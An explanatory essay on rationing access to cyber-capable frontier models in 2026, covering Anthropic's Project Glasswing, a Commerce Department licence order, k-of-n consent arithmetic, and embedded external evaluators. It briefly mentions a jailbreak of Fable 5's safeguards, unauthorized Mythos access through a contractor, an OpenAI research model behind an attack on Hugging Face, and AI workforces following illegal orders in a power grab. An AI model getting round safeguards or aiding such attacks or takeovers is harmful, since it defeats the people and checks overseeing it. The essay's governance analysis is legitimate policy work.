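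Both teams were on the defenders' side, and PHP's volunteers and staff had time to write a repair. They almost released it before any attacks began, but technical details leaked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the repair. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a set of decoy servers received the first request that looked like an attack about 16 hours before the official release. European and British cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and some sites, including parts of Wikipedia, went offline until they could install the repair.

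The damage seems to have been limited. In late October SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported real attacks but no mass exploitation. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and got into a network linked to the US government. By December people in the industry were arguing over whether the response had been an overreaction, the question Irei (2026) posed in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Low damage can't settle that, because a successful emergency response would also have kept damage low.

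OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do, though it acknowledged that the same capabilities help attackers. But Wiz's discovery shows that a second team can find the same flaw within weeks, and the next such team may not report it. Calif also used only generally available models, and it credited its knowledge of PHP's history more than the model. So the defenders got their head start by looking first, and exclusive access to a model had little to do with it.

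AI also shortens the time between finding a flaw and being able to use it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reported that AI-assisted researchers took two weeks to build working attacks from a bug that had stumped human developers. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), a security executive said that defenders have always depended on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable", and that this gap is closing fast.

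Repairs can even help attackers, because a published repair shows where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI took security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and gave them to GLM-5.3. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One click by a user was enough for an attack to succeed. Defenders who get a capability six months before everyone else may therefore gain less than six months, unless people also install repairs sooner. Many of the servers exposed to the PHP flaws were running outdated versions.

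### More holders can mean more defenders

The strongest objection to keeping the number of holders small is that it also keeps out defenders. Konwinski argues that safety comes from error correction, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a public research commons with its own computing power and access to the best models. In the formula, M, the harm from each misuse, would then fall as n, the number of holders, rises.

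The harm from each misuse would have to fall quickly as the number of holders grows. While misuse is rare, doubling the number of equally risky holders doubles the expected number of misuses, so total harm drops only if each misuse becomes less than half as bad. This condition is hard to meet when one developer has a capability and considers sharing it with 200 others, but much easier once the capability has spread. Adding 200 defenders to 5,000 people who have already downloaded the weights raises the number of holders by 4%, so total harm falls if their access makes each misuse 4% less harmful. The defenders are probably also more trustworthy than the people they join.

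In cybersecurity, it may already be too late to keep the number of holders small. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks with AI. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought such capabilities could be limited to benign users. Calling the debate moot goes too far, because Kimi K3 did badly on the most severe tasks a month later. Restricting the best models still gives defenders some advantage, but it lasts only months, and defenders who have to wait most of that time for approval get little from it.

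Adding more holders also doesn't by itself get more flaws fixed. Volunteers maintain much of the software that the internet depends on, and a thousand new people with a strong model can find flaws faster than a few volunteers can fix them. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders who lack resources, but some of them may need staff more than access.

### Where attackers keep the advantage

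Konwinski's examples are fields in which people survive most mistakes and learn from them. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash. An engineered pandemic might leave people much less opportunity to learn.

Biology also differs from software because a better model doesn't guarantee a better defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting protein behaviour may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A cure also needs testing, manufacture and delivery to billions of people. If a hundred more laboratories get a strong biology model, the number of possible attackers rises at once, but the harm from each attack may hardly fall for years.

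Limits on large training runs could also miss the danger. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that running models on local hardware removes any chance of detecting their use for chemical or biological weapons, and that nuclear-style inspections are no longer enough.

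These are reasons to restrict biological capabilities for longer than cyber ones, and to act before they spread. Pilz and colleagues urge governments to respond early to capabilities that favour attack, and note that a joint pause by developers probably works only while few of them have the capability. They also recommend controlling physical inputs. Someone with a downloaded model still needs DNA, equipment and the skill to use them, and a company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse an order no matter how many people have the model.

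## What happened when access to the strongest models was rationed in 2026?

In 2026 two companies and then the US government limited who could use the models that were best at breaking into computers.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations | Anthropic, after talks with the government |
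| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | Commerce Department and Anthropic |
| 26 June | Claude Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions | Commerce Department |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| July | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | The public | The companies, once the government had lifted its limits |
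| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations, number not stated | Anthropic |

### Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It had found a flaw that everyone had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model had also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access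 into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use them first. It picked partners whose systems make up a large part of what an attacker could target, and committed up to $100 million in free use. It didn't explain why it stopped at about 50 organisations instead of 20 or 500.

The list failed to keep out outsiders on the very first day, when the Discord group described earlier reached the model with the help of a contractor's access. On 23 April Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor. If the report is right, the model had more holders than the official count for about two weeks, and Anthropic either didn't know or hadn't managed to stop it.

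Anthropic then wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for roughly 120 in all. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional parties with the government.

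On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new member organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed. How they settled the matter isn't public, but Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government in the preceding weeks. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so the new members would have a head start of perhaps a year at most.

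Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. This criterion reflects how much harm a partner could suffer, but the risk of misuse depends on how likely the partner is to cause harm or let somebody else cause it. On that risk, Anthropic said only that each new member had to meet its security requirements. Neither company nor the government seems to have published an estimate of the risk per holder at any stage.

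OpenAI was more open, but it also reserved some access for selected defenders. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes a programme with several tiers, starting with GPT-5.5 for general use. In May, OpenAI began offering a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

### The order of 12 June

On the day Anthropic announced its expansion, President Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test for which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary programme for their developers. Participating developers can let the government test a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity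 Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers and the government would choose those partners together. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* interpreted this to mean that the administration would help pick the members of programmes like Glasswing.

The order also aimed to widen access by directing the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the covered models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It expressly did not create a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

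Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable's safeguards pass questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a different model (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic meant Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, for a much smaller group.

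On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use either model without a licence, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

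Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this was the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. So an order about foreigners also cut off every American customer. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so its partners apparently kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

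### Three explanations for one order

Press reports gave different reasons for the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's statement that Amazon had warned about "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards) and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported similar warnings from Amazon and other companies, as well as officials' concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecoms provider. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributed the order to concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos.

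All three accounts may be partly true, but they call for different remedies. A jailbreak works for American criminals and foreign spies alike, so it calls for better safeguards for all users. If the problem is one doubtful partner, the remedy is to remove that partner. For example, if 199 partners each have a 0.05% chance of misusing the model in a year and one has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one misuse is 18.5%. Removing the doubtful partner lowers it to 9.5%, while removing a hundred of the others lowers it only to 14.3%. A ban on all foreign nationals makes most sense as a precaution against espionage, though it also excludes legitimate users such as a British hospital's security team.

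Anthropic disputed the evidence about jailbreaking. It said that the government had described the method only verbally, and that the method seemed to consist of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique turned up a few minor, known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If that is right, the technique added almost nothing to the total risk of misuse. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

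Anthropic also conceded that perfect protection is probably impossible, and that somebody will probably find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous capabilities. It relied on making such jailbreaks hard to find and on monitoring for their use. It believed the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases if regulators applied it to the whole industry.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the government can lawfully dictate who uses an AI system. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick that raised questions about what the action meant for other AI developers. A month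 later the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One department was therefore able to cut off a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

### Two lists on one day

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including government agencies and major companies. Anthropic said they "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a post quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place, and reserved the right to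 change the list "at any time". Neither side has explained what Anthropic did to satisfy him, or why some of the roughly 200 earlier partners weren't on the list.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a similarly restricted group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company hadn't expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. DW reported that officials feared foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use such models to find flaws in software. That fear is a reason for caution about who gets access, but it doesn't explain why 20 partners were acceptable for one company's model and 100 for another's.

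Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 while Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed off. The formula for misuse shows how that could make sense. If 100 vetted institutions each have a 0.1% chance of misusing Mythos in a year, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. If Fable has 300 million users, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of getting round its safeguards and doing serious harm, the chance of at least one misuse is 26%. With one in 100 million, it is 95%. These figures are invented, but even a tiny failure rate matters with so many users, so the government had reason to worry more about a jailbreak of Fable than about the vetted users of Mythos.

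The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up with the wrong people. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

### A list that nobody could read

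The government kept its role in choosing who gets early access. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026, reposted) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Quartz (2026), summarising the same reporting, described a programme called Gold Eagle, under which companies would need government approval before bringing partners into a launch.

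A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, noted that the White House calls participation voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagree. Both descriptions could be accurate. OpenAI received only a request about GPT-5.6, but it came less than two weeks after the government's order had led Anthropic to shut down its best models, and a company in that position might well treat a request as an order.

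The programme Trump asked for in June was ready by August. The government showed it to selected companies but wouldn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether allied governments could be among them. Fortune (2026) reported that the models covered and the capability thresholds were also secret. Some details leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described secure storage for the models, detailed logs of who accesses them, and review by several officials instead of a single office. Those measures would make theft or abuse by one reviewer harder, although outsiders can't check whether the reviewers follow them.

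The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September companies were competing for a place on the list without knowing how to get one. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the rules were still unpublished that month.

Meanwhile Anthropic moved from inviting partners to taking applications. On 6 October it opened a wider verification programme for security teams, with three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. By November it was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, so cost excludes fewer qualifying organisations. Anthropic describes the vetting as its own and doesn't say what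 part, if any, the government's list plays in it.

### Too many holders, or the wrong person choosing them?

The White House argued in April, and again through the June order, that Anthropic's lists were too wide. The Discord group's access supports that view, because it shows that approving an organisation also means relying on its contractors. So does the reported worry about a partner's links to China, if it was well founded. But neither shows that 200 holders were too many. The group got in when there were only about 50, and better checks on contractors would have helped as much then as with 200.

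Critics on the other side objected to who decided which organisations got access. Anthropic had made that decision by itself when it gave some organisations early access, and OpenAI had criticised that approach in April. Two months later OpenAI made the same complaint about the government, writing that official control over access should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and companies, including people working on cyber defence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the arrangement wasn't the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

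Foreign defenders had even less say. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Anthropic had chosen partners in more than 15 countries at the start of June, but the list Lutnick approved at the end of the month contained only American institutions, even though attackers could still target hospitals and power grids elsewhere.

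Secrecy made both complaints harder to answer. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the government's preview. A large developer that knows the rules can prepare for them, while a small one has to guess. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that access decisions are moving out of open politics and into national security.

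Anthropic's relationship with the government gave critics another reason to worry. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. None of the reporting shows that the June order was a reprisal, and OpenAI faced limits too. Still, a reprisal would be hard to recognise because the list was secret and the order unexplained.

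Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and objected mainly to how officials had used that power. It wanted a transparent, fair process, set by statute and based on technical facts. In April it had also suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and public agencies, might eventually be a better place for work like Glasswing.

### What one gatekeeper can do

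The case against letting many actors hold frontier AI usually assumes that someone can keep the number low. In June, Anthropic did so within hours of Lutnick's letter, cutting the number of customers with access to Fable 5 from hundreds of millions to none. This was possible only because no customer held the weights. The government's vetting plan would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Officials can therefore limit how many people have the newest closed models, but only until a downloadable model catches up.

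The order was meant to prevent misuse, but it also concentrated access to the models. It restricted foreign nationals and led Anthropic to cut off its customers but didn't forbid the company's American staff to use either model, so Anthropic had nearly exclusive access for two weeks. The voluntary 30-day review could have a similar result, since the developer and the executive branch might be the only ones with access for up to a month. That matters because the likeliest routes to a power grab may involve a head of government working with a leading AI company.

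For the same reason, a long list of customers may give little protection against a power grab. Suppose 200 organisations each have a 1% chance of using their access to detect and expose a plot in time. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. But if there is an 80% chance that the plotters can cut off everyone's access first, the chance of success falls to 17%. Doubling the list to 400 raises that only to about 20%, whereas halving the chance of a cut-off to 40% raises it to 52%.

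The two developers were also not fully independent of each other. Both restricted their best models within two weeks because of the same administration. OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials since before the order to Anthropic, so the order alone doesn't explain OpenAI's restraint. But a president who wanted to keep rival models out of other people's hands might not find two companies much harder to restrict than one.

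The episode offers some evidence that holders watch one another. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Amazon's cloud business, among others, so Amazon had the access to test Anthropic's models and a reason to care whether they were safe. It also develops competing models, which gave it a competitive reason to complain. Whatever its motive, Amazon could only raise the alarm, and the government had to act on it.

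Critics saw the government's controls as overreach. The pushback came from a member of Congress, lawyers, journalists who obtained the letters, and the companies, which objected publicly. The controls lasted 18 days. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much this pressure shortened the controls, but none of these critics needed a frontier model to apply it.

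## Can access be spread without letting each holder act alone?

In June one official could decide for every holder of Mythos. Under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic holder decides for the rest. A k-of-n rule lies between these extremes by requiring the consent of at least k of the n holders for an action. For example, ten firms might all use a model to look for flaws, but need six signatures before any of them publishes an unrepaired one. The danger then depends on k as well as n.

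### How many should have to agree?

Suppose five holders judge an act as in the curse model, where each sees its true value plus a random error. Each favours an act worth −1 with probability e = 15.9%. The chance that at least k of the n holders favour it is

the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. A holder favours an act worth +1 with probability 84.1%, which then takes the place of e.

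| Holders who must agree, out of five | Chance that a harmful act (V* = −1) goes ahead | Chance that the rule blocks a good act (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Requiring two of the five holders to sign, instead of one, cuts the chance of the harmful act by more than two thirds and rarely blocks a good act, because at least two holders nearly always recognise one. Requiring all five signatures instead of four lowers the chance of the harmful act by about a quarter of a percentage point and raises the chance of losing the good one by 40 points.

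The number of signatures a group should require depends on the stakes. Each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the act is good by 5.3 (84.1 / 15.9), and each vote against cancels one in favour. If good and harmful acts are equally common, the odds that an act is good are 5.3 to 1 after a 3–2 vote and 149 to 1 after a 4–1 vote. The group should therefore require four signatures only if the damage from a harmful act would be more than 5.3 times the benefit from a good one, and five only if it would be more than 149 times the benefit. Publishing the weights of a model that can design a virus might justify requiring five signatures, but publishing an ordinary software flaw would not.

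A government that keeps admitting holders also has to raise k, the number of signatures required, or the curse will slowly return. If k stays at three, the harmful act goes ahead 3.1% of the time with five holders, 20% with ten and 64% with twenty. Requiring three signatures out of twenty is therefore slightly riskier than requiring one out of five. Requiring 11 out of twenty would bring the chance below 0.01%.

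Correlated errors weaken the rule. If the correlation between any two holders' errors is 0.5, at least three of five approve the harmful act about 11% of the time, compared with 3.1% if their errors were independent. All five approve it 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.01%. Holders who take advice from similar AI models may well have errors this correlated.

Joint consent also protects against malice, whereas an appeal to conformity does not. If each of five holders has a 1% chance of trying to misuse a model in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is 4.9%. The chance that at least two try is 0.1%, and they would still have to find each other.

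The same arithmetic applies to a head of government who needs a company's help to seize power. If each of five companies has a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 41%, but the chance that at least three agree is 0.9%. Requiring three companies' consent to use the dangerous capability would therefore make the plot much harder.

But the companies may also need the capability to defend against the plot, and then a high k helps the plotters. When three of the five must agree, it takes three plotters to block a defence. When four must agree, two are enough, and the chance that there are at least two is 8.1%. When all five must agree, one is enough, and the chance is back to 41%.

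### When nobody can hold the act back

Joint consent works only if something prevents the act until enough holders have agreed. This is fairly simple on a developer's servers, because the software can refuse a certain kind of request until it has three valid signatures.

Preventing holders from acting alone is harder once other people have the weights. Cryptographers can split a key into five pieces so that any three restore it and any two reveal nothing about it. Five holders could each keep one piece of a key that encrypts a model's weights. But someone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who copies the decrypted file can run it again without the other holders, so the three-piece rule protects only the first use.

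Some acts cannot be put behind an approval step. Once ten firms know about a flaw, any employee can post it online. A rule about publication would have to rely on punishment afterwards or limit who learns of the flaw.

Waiting for signatures also takes time. Suppose all five holders would favour a public warning about an attack, but each independently has an 80% chance of replying within an hour. The chance that at least three reply in time is 94%, but the chance that all five do is 33%. Holders could set different thresholds for different acts, such as letting any one of them suspend a model for a day but requiring four to release it. One pessimist could then delay a good act for a day but not block it permanently.

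Companies that share an investor or fear the same president may all sign for the same reason. If there is a 2% chance that a president pressures all five into approving a wrongful act, the chance of a wrongful act is at least 2%, however many of the five signatures are required.

### Sharing under rules of use

In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers share their strongest capabilities with several stakeholders, under rules about what each may do with them. A legislature might use a model to examine military contracts, and a court might use it to analyse evidence, but neither could use it to write cyberattacks. Sharing reduces the danger of exclusive access, and the rules keep each new holder's p lower than unrestricted use would. But if the rules bind only the new holders, the developer can still do whatever it could before.

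*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes one way to enforce rules of use. People could use the most capable systems only through hosted interfaces or formal access agreements, and could not download them. Identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access would ensure that every use could be traced to an accountable party. Most proposals for sharing access assume that the model will exist, but this one would also set a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules.

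Putting every holder behind the same safeguards lowers everyone's p, but a single flaw in those safeguards could then give all of them unrestricted access to the model. Revocation also carries a risk, because a host that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a legislature, perhaps when the legislature starts to question the host.

One remedy is to keep a second copy of the model on servers that another body controls. Suppose each site has a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen, and plotters have a 50% chance of seizing any one site. With two independent sites, the risk of theft rises to about 4% per year, while the chance that the plotters can cut everyone off falls from 50% to 25%.

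### One project that trains and many companies that sell

A forum proposal would divide up the work of AI development rather than votes over it. A single Western project would do all the pre-training and check the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could also train its models further when that work required it, for example to produce AI agents that do AI research. The law would ban it from doing anything else. More than five private companies would fine-tune its models, build products, sell access and test safety for particular uses.

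This arrangement would end the race between western developers, as any merger would. Unlike an ordinary merged company, the project couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend huge profits on lobbying, because it would have no customers outside those companies.

The arrangement offers much less protection against a power grab by the project itself. In the scenario that worries Cotra most, the leader grows powerful by using its AI for research and need not sell anything. The restricted project could do the same, because it would have the newest model and a licence to run AI researchers on it. A ban on selling would not prevent this, so outsiders would have to monitor what the project did internally. According to the proposal itself, more work is needed to show that such limits could hold.

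The companies would also depend on the project. If they fine-tuned on its servers, the project could favour some companies and cut off others. If they received the weights instead, thieves could steal them from at least six places. Lawmakers could give the companies a joint vote on when the project trains its next model, but every company would profit from a better one, so they would probably vote the same way.

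*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route to a single project, which would be a public-private partnership of allied countries led by the United States. If the partnership did well, private developers would join it, and it would get the most advanced chips first and perhaps eventually all of them. The paper says this wouldn't amount to banning private developers from training frontier models, but the effect might be much the same for a developer that couldn't buy the chips.

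The plan acknowledges that going from perhaps four projects to one would concentrate development further, and that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market. It adds that very few organisations will be able to train frontier models anyway if costs keep rising into the hundreds of billions of dollars. An alliance could at least divide control between governments, so no single president could direct the project. That would require the other members to have a real vote, and the June order showed how little say they have when the companies and the export laws are American.

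### Selling whatever the company uses

Cotra would keep the number of developers the same. Her first proposal is to require companies to sell anyone the models they use internally. No company could then keep a much stronger model for itself, and outsiders could see roughly how capable the best models were. The leading company would also have to prepare each model for sale before using it internally, which would give it less time to extend its lead.

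The rule would do this by increasing the number of holders. In April, it would have required Anthropic either to sell Mythos Preview to everyone or to stop using it. Glasswing, with its 50 partners, would have broken the rule. A company could comply by selling a version with strong safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable. But if its own staff used a version without those safeguards, the company would still have exclusive access to the dangerous capabilities. Regulators would have to decide whether the two versions count as one model.

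Companies also need to test models before they sell them. OpenAI never meant to release the research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a strict rule would have kept OpenAI from running it, but a rule with an exemption for testing would have allowed the attack. Equal access to a model also doesn't mean equal use of it, because a company with enough chips to run a million copies has a large advantage over a customer who can afford a hundred.

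Cotra's second proposal is to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to guard against secret retraining. This avoids the trade-off between having few holders and having many. Many power grabs need an AI workforce that will follow illegal orders. If the models refuse, g falls no matter how few rivals the developer has, and nobody has to sell a dangerous model.

Training models to obey the law offers less protection against people who can change the law. A president with a compliant legislature could legalise each step of a takeover, and a law-abiding model would then help carry it out. Models would also need some way to handle orders whose legality is disputed, as many would be in a constitutional crisis. And if training fails to produce the intended behaviour in one model, it may fail in the same way in all of them.

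A company could hide an internal model or a retraining run, so Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance with both proposals.

### Outsiders who can inspect but not deploy

In October and November 2026, two companies let outside assessors work inside them. These assessors can study models, training data and internal records, but have no authority to release or deploy anything. In principle, they add a check on the developer without adding another holder who can act alone. The main reason for letting them in, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and could not have caught the Hugging Face attack that way because it arose much earlier in development.

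Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

The first results came out three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important question, even though it depends on the company for access.

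A second document shows how much the company can still withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which bears directly on whether a small lead is about to become a large one. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR had the right to say so.

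Members of the British parliament then tried to see the evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report. White accepted METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason was that the missing information could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern about racing, but withholding the information also keeps the evidence from the rivals best able to check the finding.

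OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, though Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.

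Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the concern is a power grab, the ban on publishing is the most serious restriction, because a plotter's best model would probably be one the company never released.

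Critics say the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that their access falls short. Apollo's agreement, which he quotes, also bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, so an employee who wanted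 to expose a plot would need a better channel.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole approach because Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry, and cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's November review of the risk report at least shows that such ties don't prevent disagreement. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since a company planning a power grab could dismiss the assessors.

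Sending reviewers home would be a warning sign, provided that companies rarely do such things for ordinary reasons. Suppose 1% of reviews take place at a company with a plot to hide, and such a company blocks important evidence 80% of the time. If honest companies block it in 5% of reviews, then seeing evidence blocked raises the chance of a plot from 1% to 14%. If honest companies block it in half of all reviews, the chance rises only to 1.6%, and nobody would take much notice. Routine redaction on commercial grounds therefore not only removes evidence but also gives a plotter an innocent explanation for blocking it.

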